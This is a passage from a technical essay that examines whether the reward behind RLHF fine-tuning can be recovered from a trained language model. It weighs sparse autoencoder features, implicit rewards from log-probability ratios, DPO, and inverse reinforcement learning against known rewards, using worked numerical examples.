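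Using absolute values is partly justified, because a model that has learned to avoid "horrible" may need to represent that word as much as one that has learned to write "great". But it also removes the sign of the reward, so the method can't distinguish a model that has learned the table from one that has learned its opposite. If the team had multiplied every value in the table by −1, so that insults earned reward and praise lost it, the same descriptions would have received the same scores. The method would also miss a sign error like the one about "precious".

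The score also depends on how GPT-4 words its description. The same praise-related feature gets 5.0 points if GPT-4 gives "great" and "good" as examples, 1.9 if it mentions only "good", and possibly none if it writes "evaluative adjectives". To measure what the model has learned about the value of "good", one would have to look at how its activations respond to the word, which a score based on descriptions doesn't do.

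### The run with a classifier as the reward

In a separate run with Pythia-70M, the reward came from a sentiment classifier built on DistilBERT, a small language model. A classifier has no word values to look up, so the team counted descriptions by topic. In the fine-tuned model, 21 of the 50 descriptions mentioned opinions or reviews of films, compared with 13 in the base model. In one layer of the fine-tuned model, eight of the ten descriptions did.

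This difference is weak evidence. If both models had the same share of film-opinion features and the features were drawn independently, a gap of eight or more would appear about one time in seven. The two counts may also cover different categories, because the paper describes the 21 features as mentioning opinions or reviews and the 13 as focused on sentiment in film reviews, which is narrower.

The team found even the base model's count suspicious, since a general language model is unlikely to devote a quarter of its most reliable features to opinions about films. GPT-4 based its descriptions only on film reviews, so it could easily describe a feature that detects negative opinions of any kind as detecting negative opinions about films. The team recommended more varied texts for future work. Using only the first 50 tokens of each review probably added to the problem, because reviews often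 begin by naming the film. Many of the descriptions for the fine-tuned model concern titles, names or the beginnings of texts.

The full list of descriptions also contains little information about what earned reward. Three of the 50 name negative sentiment or criticism, and only one mentions a positive judgement, although the run rewarded positive reviews. Marks and colleagues conclude that they cannot show the model "properly internalized" the reward.

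Neither run had a control to separate the effect of the reward from other effects of training. The models wrote many film reviews during PPO, which alone might have changed their features. Training a second copy of each model with random rewards, and a third with the table's values shuffled among the words, would have provided such a control.

### Whether autoencoder features are real

The comparison also depends on the autoencoders' hidden units corresponding to something in the model. If they don't, describing them shows nothing about what the model learned. This correspondence was an open question in 2023, and several teams have since tested it.

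One test is to retrain the same autoencoder from a different random starting point. Paulo and Belrose did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), using an autoencoder of about 131,000 units on Meta's Llama 3 8B, and found that only 30% of the features were shared between runs. Autoencoders with the ReLU design and sparsity penalty that Marks and colleagues used were more consistent than those with the newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the most active units and sets the rest to zero.

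Keeping only the features that recur is sensible, and later evidence partly supports it. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 units. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if its best match there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 30%, but their autoencoders were eight times larger and trained on a different model.

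Gerasimov's team then found that removing features that recurred in nearly every run damaged the autoencoder's reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many features that almost never recurred. The rarely recurring features also tended to respond to superficial things such as word fragments. So by selecting for recurrence, Marks and colleagues probably kept the features that matter more to the model. However, Marks's test compared two autoencoders of different sizes, while Gerasimov's compared many of the same size.

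Selecting features this way can also miss information. Gerasimov's team found that rarely recurring features still lie in much the same region of activation space from one run to the next, but that each autoencoder divides this region differently. If a model stored word values there, the information might be present in every run without any single feature recurring reliably enough to make the top ten.

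Recurrence doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder finds most of the features, either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time. They trained four kinds of autoencoder on these activations, each with 3,200 units, enough for one per direction. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three kinds recovered only 7–9%, though all four reconstructed about 71% of the variance in the activations. Almost all the recovered directions were common ones.

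This matters for a table of word values because most of its 7,500 entries are rare in film reviews. A model could represent many of these values in features that the autoencoders fail to find, while common features about films and reviews fill the top ten. However, the artificial features were independent of one another, unlike real features, and the test did not include the older ReLU design. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, got almost perfect recovery with that design on a simpler artificial problem, measured by MMCS against the true features. The design worked only when the autoencoder had enough units and the sparsity penalty was within a certain range. Marks and colleagues chose their penalty for good sparsity and reconstruction, but the 71% figure shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct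 well while recovering the true features poorly.

Heap and colleagues' main experiment is closer to the reward study because it used Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the original models and on copies with random weights. A language model described the features, and the team measured how well it could use each description to pick out the tokens that activated the feature. The descriptions were often about as accurate for the random copies as for the originals. The gap in accuracy was larger for small models such as Pythia-70M, so the problem may be less serious at the sizes that Marks and colleagues studied.

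Even a random network receives a different input for each token, so it can produce features that are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, while those in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range. Single-token features are a particular problem for a score based on word values. A feature that responds only to "great" may show only that the network can tell "great" from other tokens, which it can do without training. If the feature's description names the word, the score still rises by 3.1 points.

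Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. On Google's Gemma-2-2B, they gave each hidden unit a random direction and kept its cosine similarity to that direction at 0.8 or more during training. The resulting features scored 0.88 for how well their descriptions worked, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. One description from these partly random autoencoders reads "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals", wording that would score well on VADER's table.

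These directions were only partly random, because a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature perpendicular to that point. In a space with thousands of dimensions this is a very close match, so the autoencoder may have learned a good deal within the limit. When the team fixed the directions completely, reconstruction fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The team presents its results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders and does not claim that the method fails. Heap and colleagues express a similar reservation.

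Both the base models and the fine-tuned models in the reward study were trained networks, so the results on random networks can't explain why the scores rose. But those results do show that a score of 58.1 doesn't measure how much of the table a model has learned. Judging the rise requires knowing how much the score varies when the model stays the same. The team could have measured this by training several pairs of autoencoders on the base model from different starting points and having GPT-4 describe the features each time. If the scores then differed by 30 points, the rise in Pythia-70M would mean little. The scores rose for all three models, but this strengthens the evidence only slightly, because three increases out of three would happen one time in eight if each score were equally likely to rise or fall.

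Other tools may find features more reliably. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small language model in which only a few MLP neurons are active at a time. This makes the neurons easy to interpret, so researchers can use them as a known set of features to look for. A transcoder, which learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, recovered the neurons' directions with 52.6% higher cosine similarity than a sparse autoencoder did. Reward training on such a model would give researchers both a known table of word values and a known set of features.

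## Reading the reward from changes in token probabilities

Autoencoders and probes can find information in a model's activations that plays no part in what the model writes. Output probabilities avoid this problem, because the model writes by drawing from them, and they have an exact relation to the reward when training reaches its optimum. Solving the optimal policy's formula for the reward gives β times the log of an output's new probability over its old one, plus β log *Z*(*x*). Researchers call the first part the implicit reward:

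$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}$$

Anyone who can run both the fine-tuned model and the reference model can compute the log-ratio part of the reward for any text, including text that neither model is likely to produce. The other part, β log *Z*(*x*), is the same for every output to a given prompt. Implicit rewards therefore give the differences in reward between outputs to the same prompt, but they can't show whether one prompt's outputs earn more than another's.

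### A one-token example

Suppose a model answers a prompt with a single token. The base model writes "good" with probability 0.2, "bad" with probability 0.2 and something else with probability 0.6. The rewards are 1, −1 and 0, and β is 0.5. The optimal policy multiplies the three probabilities by e², e⁻² and 1, which gives 1.478, 0.027 and 0.6, and then divides each by their sum, *Z* = 2.105.

| Token | Reward | Base model | Optimal policy | Implicit reward | Implicit reward + β log *Z* |
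|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1 | 0.2 | 0.702 | 0.628 | 1 |
| bad | −1 | 0.2 | 0.013 | −1.372 | −1 |
| other | 0 | 0.6 | 0.285 | −0.372 | 0 |

Each implicit reward is 0.372 below the true one, so the differences between implicit rewards exactly match the true differences. The other tokens had a reward of 0 but lost more than half their probability because "good" gained so much. A fall in probability therefore does not show that a token's reward was negative. Wrongly assuming that β was 1 would double the differences but keep their order and proportions.

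### What breaks the identity in practice

Training usually stops before the optimum. Suppose each token's logit can change independently of the others. The first exact gradient step on the objective then changes a token's logit in proportion to its base probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. If two words have the same reward but base probabilities of 0.2 and 0.002, the common word's logit moves 100 times as far, even though both words would have the same implicit reward at the optimum. Early in training, the implicit reward therefore depends on how common a word is as well as on its actual reward, which is a serious problem for a table of mostly rare words. Real networks share weights between words, so a rare word's logit may rise along with that of a common word of similar meaning, but not necessarily by the right amount.

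The probabilities of outputs that the policy never samples can also drift. A token that goes from one in a billion to one in ten million has a log ratio of 4.6, compared with 1.26 for "good" in the example. Such a change adds almost nothing to the KL divergence, so training does little to correct it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) encountered this problem when it treated the log difference between two base models as a reward and searched for the tokens with the highest and lowest values. It therefore multiplies each token's log ratio by the average of the token's two probabilities. This removes the spurious rare tokens but also changes the ranking. In the one-token example, the weighted scores are 0.57 for "good", −0.29 for "bad" and −0.33 for the other tokens, so "bad" ranks above the other tokens even though they have a higher reward. The weighting is useful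 for finding the largest changes in behaviour, but not for recovering a table of values.

In longer texts, a token's log ratio may not reflect that token's reward, even though the tokens' log ratios add up to the log ratio of the whole text. Suppose a text consists of "so" or "too", each with probability 0.5, followed by "good" or "bad". Only the second word earns a reward, again 1 or −1, and β is 0.5. The base model writes "good" 80% of the time after "so" and 20% of the time after "too".

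| Text | Implicit reward of first token | Implicit reward of "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| so good | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| too good | −0.43 | 0.77 | 0.34 |

The sums agree, as they should, because the two texts receive the same reward, but the individual tokens' shares are misleading. "So" appears better than "too" by 0.66 because it more often leads to "good", although neither word is itself rewarded. The value of "good" also appears to vary by a factor of seven.

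*TokenRatio* (2026) derives a correction for comparing tokens after different openings. It adds β times the KL divergence of the optimal policy's next-token probabilities from the base model's. In the example, this changes the value of "good" to 0.4 after "so" and 1.6 after "too". Each corrected value is an advantage, which is the reward of 1 minus the base model's average reward at that point (0.6 after "so" and −0.6 after "too"). The corrected values therefore measure how much better a token is than expected, rather than its reward in the table.

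Two other papers give more reasons for caution with single tokens. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that one common method fits the log ratio of a whole answer to a correctness label, then uses that ratio to score unfinished answers, which the training never covered. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked the size of each token's implicit reward during training. The ranking of tokens moved closer to the final ranking over time, but the overlap between the top 20% of tokens and the final top 20% remained limited, so a token-level reading depends partly on when training stopped.

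Computing the implicit reward over whole texts avoids the problem of shares. For the reward based on VADER's table, one could compute the implicit reward of many reviews and regress it on how often each word occurs, with a separate constant for each prompt. If the model is at the optimum and the reward stays within its limits, the coefficients would equal the table's values divided by five. Kendall's tau between the coefficients and the table's values would then measure recovery directly.

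### Training on preferences through the implicit reward

*Direct Preference Optimization*, by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, uses the implicit reward for training instead of measurement. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preferences in one step, without a separate reward model. It starts from the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the chance that someone prefers one output to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

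$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Since β log *Z*(*x*) is the same for both outputs, it cancels, and the implicit reward can take the place of *r*. DPO then adjusts the language model to minimise

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over pairs in which someone preferred *y_w* to *y_l*. Each step makes the preferred output more probable relative to the other. The step is large when the implicit reward ranks the pair the wrong way round and small when it already ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

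Any policy is exactly optimal for its own implicit reward, so DPO has no separate stage in which the policy can fall short of the reward model. But the implicit reward may not match the reward behind the preferences. In the one-token example, the reward difference of 2 means that "good" should beat "bad" in 88% of comparisons. If "good" wins nine out of ten comparisons, the best estimate of the difference is the log odds, log 9, or about 2.2. If it wins eight, the estimate is 1.4. If it wins all ten, which would happen 28% of the time, there is no finite best estimate, and the implicit difference keeps growing as long as training continues. So small samples can produce large errors even when the preferences follow the preference model exactly.

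### DPO with a known sentiment reward

The DPO paper tested the method in a setting where the researchers knew the reward. They fine-tuned GPT-2 large on IMDb film reviews and had it complete the beginnings of reviews. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward. In each pair of completions, the classifier labelled the one more likely to be positive as preferred, and the researchers used these pairs to train the model with DPO.

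The comparison included PPO with a reward model learned from the same pairs, PPO with direct access to the classifier, and simpler methods such as imitating the preferred completions. The team did 22 training runs with different settings, including β values from 0.05 to 5 for DPO and target divergences from 3 to 12 for PPO. After every 100 steps, they measured the average true reward and the KL divergence from the base model on test prompts. Plotting reward against KL divergence shows how much reward each method achieves at a given distance from the base model.

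DPO had the highest reward at every KL divergence. It did better even than PPO with direct access to the classifier, although DPO had seen only which completion in each pair was more positive. The PPO runs therefore fell short for reasons other than missing information about the reward, and an implicit reward computed from such a policy would reflect both the reward and the failures of training. DPO may not have reached the optimum either.

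The experiment also leaves open whether the implicit reward matches the classifier, because average reward and KL divergence describe the policy as a whole. The labels would have made an exact match impossible anyway. A completion with a 99% classifier probability of being positive is always preferred to one at 98%, just as it is to one at 2%. In the Bradley–Terry model, the size of a reward difference is inferred from how often the lower-reward completion is preferred, so close pairs would need to be labeled the other way fairly often. Because the labels contain only the order, even unlimited data would not be enough to recover the sizes of the differences.

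*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) modifies DPO to require a larger gap in implicit reward when the true gap is larger. The method is identical to DPO when the required gap is zero. In tests on sentiment and toxicity with a known reward, it gave the best available combinations of reward and KL divergence more often than DPO did. This would be expected if the size of the true gap contains useful information about the reward.

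### Testing the implicit reward on new data

An implicit reward that fits its training pairs may still rank new outputs badly. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared implicit reward models with explicit ones, which have an added output layer that returns the score. They trained both kinds from the same three language models, which had two or seven billion parameters. Each training run used one of three preference datasets. They tested each trained model on new pairs from its training dataset and on pairs from five others. They measured accuracy as the share of pairs in which the model scored the preferred output higher, so guessing would yield 50%.

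The implicit reward and the explicit model did about equally well on new pairs from the training dataset, where the explicit model won 52% of the comparisons. On the other datasets, the explicit model won over 90%, and the implicit reward scored 3 percentage points lower on average and 7 points lower at most. For example, when Google's Gemma-2B was trained on Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, both scored 70.8% on new pairs from that dataset, but on the others the implicit reward scored 59.7% and the explicit model 64.1%.

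The team then changed one thing at a time. The implicit reward did worse when the prompts changed from Reddit posts to news articles, and when the prompts stayed the same but a different model wrote the answers. But after training on conversations from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers, Gemma-2B's implicit reward was about a point better on two of the other five datasets. The labels in these tests came from people or GPT-4, so the results show how well the implicit reward matched their preferences, not whether it recovered a known rule.

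### Recognising correct answers without producing them

A possible reason for the gap is that an implicit reward model might have to learn to write good answers in order to recognise them, because raising an output's implicit reward means raising its probability. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested this explanation using Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to their start. Checking a proposed route against this exact rule is easy, but finding a valid one is hard.

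The team trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 graphs of ten points, each with one valid and one invalid route. On 200 new graphs, the implicit reward was higher for the valid route 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model. But when the researchers asked the same trained model to write a route for each graph, it produced no valid ones.

Their theory explains how this can happen. A model can score all correct answers higher than incorrect ones by a margin δ without making any correct answer more than e^(δ/β) times as probable as before. Suppose a graph has one cycle through its ten points, and the base model lists the points in random order. The cycle can start at any point and run in either direction, so 20 of the 3.6 million orders are valid, or about 1 in 181,000. Making valid orders ten times as probable would clearly separate their scores from the rest, but the model would still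 write a valid order only about once in 18,000 attempts.

This is good evidence that log ratios can recover a known rule for cases outside the training data. The model's hit rate showed no learning, so a reward test that only samples outputs can miss what a model has learned. The rule was binary, though, so the result doesn't show that log ratios recover a range of values.

### Reliance on particular tokens

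Razin and colleagues instead attribute the gap to how each kind of model learns from a pair. They assume that the network's hidden representations (its final-layer activations) stay fixed and only the output layer changes. Under this assumption, training an explicit model on a pair raises the score of a new answer if that answer's representation is more similar to the preferred answer's than to the rejected one's. The particular words don't matter, so a paraphrase of the preferred answer can also score higher.

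For an implicit reward, the words matter directly. Take answers of one token. After a small step on the pair (*y_w*, *y_l*), the implicit reward of a token *v* changes in proportion to

$$\mathbb 1[v=y_w]-\mathbb 1[v=y_l]-\pi(y_w)+\pi(y_l)$$

where 𝟙 is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. For any token outside the pair, the first two terms are zero and the rest do not depend on *v*. All tokens that never appear in training therefore rise or fall together, and their implicit rewards stay tied. The team proves that accuracy on pairs of such tokens remains at exactly 50%, however good the representations are, while an explicit model can rank them correctly. In longer answers, a different word that would fit in the same place can even lose reward, because it competes with the preferred word for probability.

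The team tested this on four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, using statements that a model could agree or disagree with. During training, the preferred answers expressed agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones expressed disagreement, such as "My judgement: no". The test used paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original answers perfectly. The explicit models also ranked the paraphrases perfectly, but the implicit rewards ranked only about 2% of the paraphrased pairs correctly.

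A result of 2% is much worse than guessing, so the implicit reward had almost completely reversed the order. The choice of words may partly explain this. Half of the rejected training answers and both agreeing paraphrases began with "My", while the disagreeing paraphrases began with "I", which no training answer did. Training would have made "My" less probable as a first word and so lowered the score of every agreeing paraphrase. This is a reliance on superficial cues, as the team concludes, but different paraphrases might have given a result much closer to 50%.

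The explicit models probably benefited from information already present in the language models. A linear separator based on the representations of the training answers ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly for instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them for base models. Information about agreement can therefore be easy to read from a model's activations even when its log ratios give the opposite ranking.

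The effects were smaller and less uniform with ordinary preference data. The team trained six models with one to eight billion parameters on either UltraFeedback (general conversations) or RewardMATH (mathematical solutions).

| Training data | Test data | Explicit model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New pairs from the same set | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
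| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New pairs from the same set | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Conversations and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward's performance dropped most when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same, which fits the theory. The gap between implicit and explicit reward models remained when the team removed the base model's probability from the implicit reward, and when they trained explicit models on the representations of every token instead of only the last. Neither difference therefore explains the gap.

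The advantage of the implicit reward on mathematics and code is harder to interpret because Lin and colleagues found the opposite. When they trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback, the explicit model scored 83.0% on the reasoning part of the benchmark RewardBench and the implicit reward scored 71.7%. On new UltraFeedback pairs, they found a gap of less than 3 points between the two, while Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than 10. The two studies used different models and settings, so it remains unclear which kind of reward is better when the subject changes.

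For a policy trained on a table of word values, this work suggests that log ratios are most reliable for words the policy often wrote during training. If "great" earned reward and "superb" never appeared, a low implicit reward for "superb" would be weak evidence that the model represents it as a bad word. The size of this problem could differ under PPO, which trains on the policy's own samples instead of fixed pairs. Another way to recover a reward from a trained policy is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward from the policy's behaviour. *IR³* (2026) used this method, and its reconstructed rewards had an average rank correlation of 0.865 with the known ones.

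## Inferring the reward from a model's outputs

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from texts alone, whereas computing an implicit reward requires the probabilities that two models give to a text. Joselowitz, Jagota and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, applied IRL to small language models fine-tuned to avoid toxic language. They knew the true reward, so they could compare it with the inferred one. Others use IRL to create rewards for training. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, infers a reward for reasoning from experts' written solutions.

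### From example texts to a reward

Max-margin IRL describes each text by a list of features φ and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum, *w*·φ. If μ(π) is the average of these features over a policy's texts, the method looks for weights that satisfy

$$w\cdot\mu(\pi_E)\;\ge\;w\cdot\mu(\pi)+1\qquad\text{for every other policy }\pi$$

where π_E is the expert, the policy whose reward one wants to know. The classical algorithm works in rounds. It finds the weights that best separate the expert from the policies tried so far, trains a new policy on those weights, and adds that policy to the list. It stops when the new policy scores about as well as the expert.

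Joselowitz and colleagues don't use rounds, because training a language model in each one would take a lot of computation. They treat the tuned model's outputs as expert examples and the earlier model's outputs as inferior ones, and train a reward model to score the expert examples higher. In the 2025 revision, the reward model is the base model with frozen weights plus a head, which is one linear layer that turns the hidden state into a number. For Pythia-70M, the head has only 512 weights.

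Let *x* be the expert output's reward minus the inferior output's reward. The loss is

$$\mathcal L(x)=-x+\max(0,-x)$$

This is −*x* for a correctly ranked pair and −2*x* for a wrongly ranked one. If the expert output scores 3 and the inferior one 1, the loss is −2; if the scores are swapped, it is 4. A wrongly ranked pair therefore has twice as strong an effect on the weights as a correctly ranked one. The loss in this form has no lowest value. Once the head ranks the pairs correctly, doubling its weights lowers the loss further, so the size of the inferred rewards depends on when training stops. The training details also list a minimum margin and a stronger penalty for mistakes, both set to 5 for the 70M model and 10 for the 410M model.

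A different loss would tie the inferred reward to the policy exactly. Suppose someone sees two outputs to the same prompt, *a* and *b*, and knows that one came from the tuned model and one from the base model. The probability that *a* came from the tuned model is

$$\frac{\pi(a)\,\pi_{\text{base}}(b)}{\pi(a)\,\pi_{\text{base}}(b)+\pi(b)\,\pi_{\text{base}}(a)}=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a)}-\log\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(b)}\right)$$

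This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, so a reward model that fits such pairs perfectly with the logistic loss returns the implicit reward divided by β, plus a constant. In principle, IRL can therefore estimate from samples what the log ratios give directly, though it needs many samples and will do badly on texts that both models rarely write. The asymmetric loss above isn't guaranteed to recover the implicit reward, because it only pushes the two groups of scores apart.

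### The adjective experiment

The team first demonstrated the method on sentences of the form "The {entity} is {adjective}". They fine-tuned Pythia-70M on sentences with toxic and non-toxic adjectives, then trained it further with a known reward: 0.5 for a non-toxic adjective, −0.5 for a toxic one, −0.3 if both kinds appeared, and 0 if neither did. They added random noise of up to ±0.2 to the nonzero rewards to keep the model from settling on a few words.

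The reward training worked. The table shows how many adjectives the model wrote for the 250 training prompts, with the number of different adjectives in brackets.

| Adjectives | Before reward training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 151 (28) | 0 (0) |
| Non-toxic | 217 (50) | 499 (31) |
| On neither list | 132 (98) | 1 (1) |

The team then ran IRL on 500 sentences, half toxic and half non-toxic. The inferred reward separated the two kinds with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.90 (an appendix gives 0.73 and 0.92). Kendall's tau between the inferred and true rewards was 0.40.

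That tau looks low partly because the true reward limits how high it can go. Apart from noise, all non-toxic adjectives earn the same reward, and so do all toxic ones. With equal numbers of each, only about half of all pairs have a predictable order, so a perfect head would reach a tau of about 0.5 in the simplest version of the measure. A head that orders 90% of the toxic–non-toxic pairs correctly and guesses on pairs within each class would get 0.40. The result is therefore consistent with a head that separates the two classes fairly well. It can't show that IRL recovers a range of reward values, because this reward function has only two apart from noise.

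The choice of examples is a bigger problem because it requires already knowing the reward. The team compared the tuned model's non-toxic outputs with only the toxic outputs of the earlier model, leaving out the 217 non-toxic adjectives that the earlier model also produced.

Without it, the results would probably be different. The tuned model used 31 non-toxic adjectives where the earlier model had used 50, so at least 19 adjectives that would have earned 0.5 no longer appear. IRL on all the outputs would tend to give those 19 a low reward, because only the "inferior" model uses them. Those low rewards would fairly describe what the tuned policy now prefers but would be wrong about the reward function.

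### Toxicity in longer texts

The larger experiment used Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, both already fine-tuned on Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. The team trained both models using PPO with a KL penalty and a reward from a toxicity classifier built on RoBERTa, a small language model. The team trained the IRL heads on 1,500 sentences and tested them on 500 more, again half toxic and half not.

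Joselowitz and colleagues report accuracies of 84.15% for the 70M model and 88.52% for the 410M model when the reward training had gone well. After a poor RLHF run, the 70M head scored 50% because it classified every sentence as non-toxic. The 410M head correctly classified 97.6% of the non-toxic sentences but only 18.4% of the toxic ones, for an overall accuracy of 58%. They propose using IRL to detect failed RLHF.

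The abstract gives a lower figure, "up to 85%", which the appendix may explain. In the appendix, the 70M head correctly classifies 99.2% of non-toxic test sentences and 50% of toxic ones, and the 410M head correctly classifies 74.0% and 95.2%. On a balanced test set, these rates give accuracies of 74.6% and 84.6%. The headline figures also don't show that the 70M head errs more often on toxic sentences and the 410M head on non-toxic ones.

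The team next retrained the models from the same starting point, using the inferred reward instead of the classifier. The table shows how often the retrained models produced toxic text on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that researchers use to provoke toxic output. The ranges show variation over 15 random seeds.

| Model | Before RLHF | True reward | Inferred reward | Inferred after poor RLHF |
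|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 12.38% | 6.71 ± 0.37% | 6.15 ± 1.02% | 16.51 ± 3.24% |
| Pythia-410M | 23.65% | 22.16 ± 1.16% | 22.29 ± 0.55% | 23.60 ± 0.46% |

For the 70M model, the inferred reward halved toxicity, as the true reward did. The 410M comparison is much less informative because the true reward lowered toxicity by only 1.5 percentage points, barely more than the variation between seeds. An inferred reward with almost no effect would have matched it.

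### Different rewards behind the same policy

Even a perfect match in behaviour would leave the reward uncertain, because many reward functions lead to the same policy. Suppose a model writes "really" or "hardly" and then "pleasant" or "horrible". Reward A gives 1 for "pleasant", −1 for "horrible" and nothing for the first word. Reward B adds 5 for "really" and −3 for "hardly" to Reward A, then subtracts the same amount at the second word, so both rewards give each phrase the same total.

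| Text | Reward A, word by word | Reward B, word by word | Total under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| really pleasant | 0, 1 | 5, −4 | 1 |
| really horrible | 0, −1 | 5, −6 | −1 |
| hardly pleasant | 0, 1 | −3, 4 | 1 |
| hardly horrible | 0, −1 | −3, 2 | −1 |

Both rewards give every text the same total, so they have the same optimal policy, with or without a KL penalty. However many samples a researcher takes from that policy, they can't tell whether "pleasant" is worth 1 everywhere, or −4 after "really" and 4 after "hardly". To decide, they have to assume that a word's value does not depend on its neighbours. This is true of a utility table, but a researcher who doesn't know the reward can't check it from the outputs.

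Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved the general result. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state (here, the text so far). One can add

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state *s* to *s′*, where γ is the discount on later rewards, and the optimal policy stays the same. In the example γ is 1, and Φ is 5 after "really", −3 after "hardly" and 0 at the start and end. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Any other change may alter it, unless one knows more about the environment.

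Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, analysed what an observer with unlimited data could infer about the reward from different kinds of policy. If the policy always takes the best action, the observer can learn which actions are best but not how much lower the reward for the others is. The observer can learn far more if the probability of each action depends exponentially on its value. If the observer also knows how strong this dependence is, only the Φ terms remain undetermined in a setting like text generation, where each token leads to exactly one next state.

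The optimal RLHF policy is of this more informative kind once we account for the base model's probabilities, which is why the implicit reward works for whole texts. The observer still has to know β, because doubling both the rewards and β gives the same policy.

The sampling method therefore affects what can be inferred about the reward. In the 2024 version of their paper, Joselowitz and colleagues generated text at temperature zero, always taking the most probable next token. This makes the outputs consistent, but it removes the frequencies that would indicate the size of the reward differences.

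Skalse and colleagues point out that whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on the purpose. Any reward with the same optimal policy is enough to train another model for the same task, but not to determine what a model learned about "pleasant".

Joselowitz's team found ambiguity in practice too. They saved a head after each of 60 training epochs on the 70M model. Eight of these heads had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) above 0.80, but their rewards differed. Three mainly gave low scores to toxic sentences, three mainly gave high scores to non-toxic ones, and two fell in between. The team regards this variety as a strength, because the heads might correspond to different human preferences and a practitioner could pick a suitable one.

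A head that gives non-toxic text 10 and toxic text 0 differs only by a constant from one that gives 0 and −10. The constant cancels in every pair, so the data contain no evidence about it. The constant doesn't change the optimal policy either, so picking the "conservative" head would make no difference to the ideal result of training, although it might affect how PPO gets there.

In the 2024 version, the 70M head's accuracy ranged from below 30% to above 80% over 30 epochs, and the team reported the best result. A score below 30% on balanced data means the head had the order mostly backwards. Picking out the good heads requires labelled examples, which someone auditing a model with an unknown reward would lack. The correlation between the inferred and true rewards was also low in that version. The team concluded that correlation alone is not enough to judge a reward model, but the low correlation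 may mean the head had found a rough division into two classes and little else about the reward.

### Whether the head needed the policy at all

The IRL head is a linear probe on the base model's activations, so it can pick up information the model encoded before fine-tuning. If the probe's training sentences are already sorted into toxic and non-toxic, it will learn to detect toxicity regardless of what the tuned policy learned, or even if there is no tuned policy.

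This seems to have happened in the larger experiment. The 1,500 training sentences come from Jigsaw, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. Joselowitz and colleagues describe the aim as learning from "perfect demonstrations", and Jigsaw's non-toxic sentences apparently stand in for the outputs of an ideally tuned model. The 410M results support this reading. RLHF hardly changed how often that model wrote toxic text, yet its head was the more accurate of the two. A head trained on the model's own outputs before and after RLHF would have had very little difference to learn from.

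The appendix also compares the heads with both the human labels and the RoBERTa classifier. The classifier was the reward in RLHF, so recovery should be measured by agreement with it. The 410M head agreed with the classifier on only 72.0% of test sentences, compared with 84.6% for the human labels. A head that labelled every sentence non-toxic would agree with the classifier on 64.2% of them, as the 70M head from the poor run did, so the 410M head was less than 8 percentage points better than a constant answer.

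IRL failed on the poor RLHF runs, where the policy had learned little, but these runs may not be a good control. Their training pairs came from the models, whose outputs had nearly the same toxicity scores before and after RLHF. If the good heads were trained on human-labelled sentences and the poor ones on model outputs, the fall from 84% to 50% may reflect the change of data instead of the quality of RLHF.

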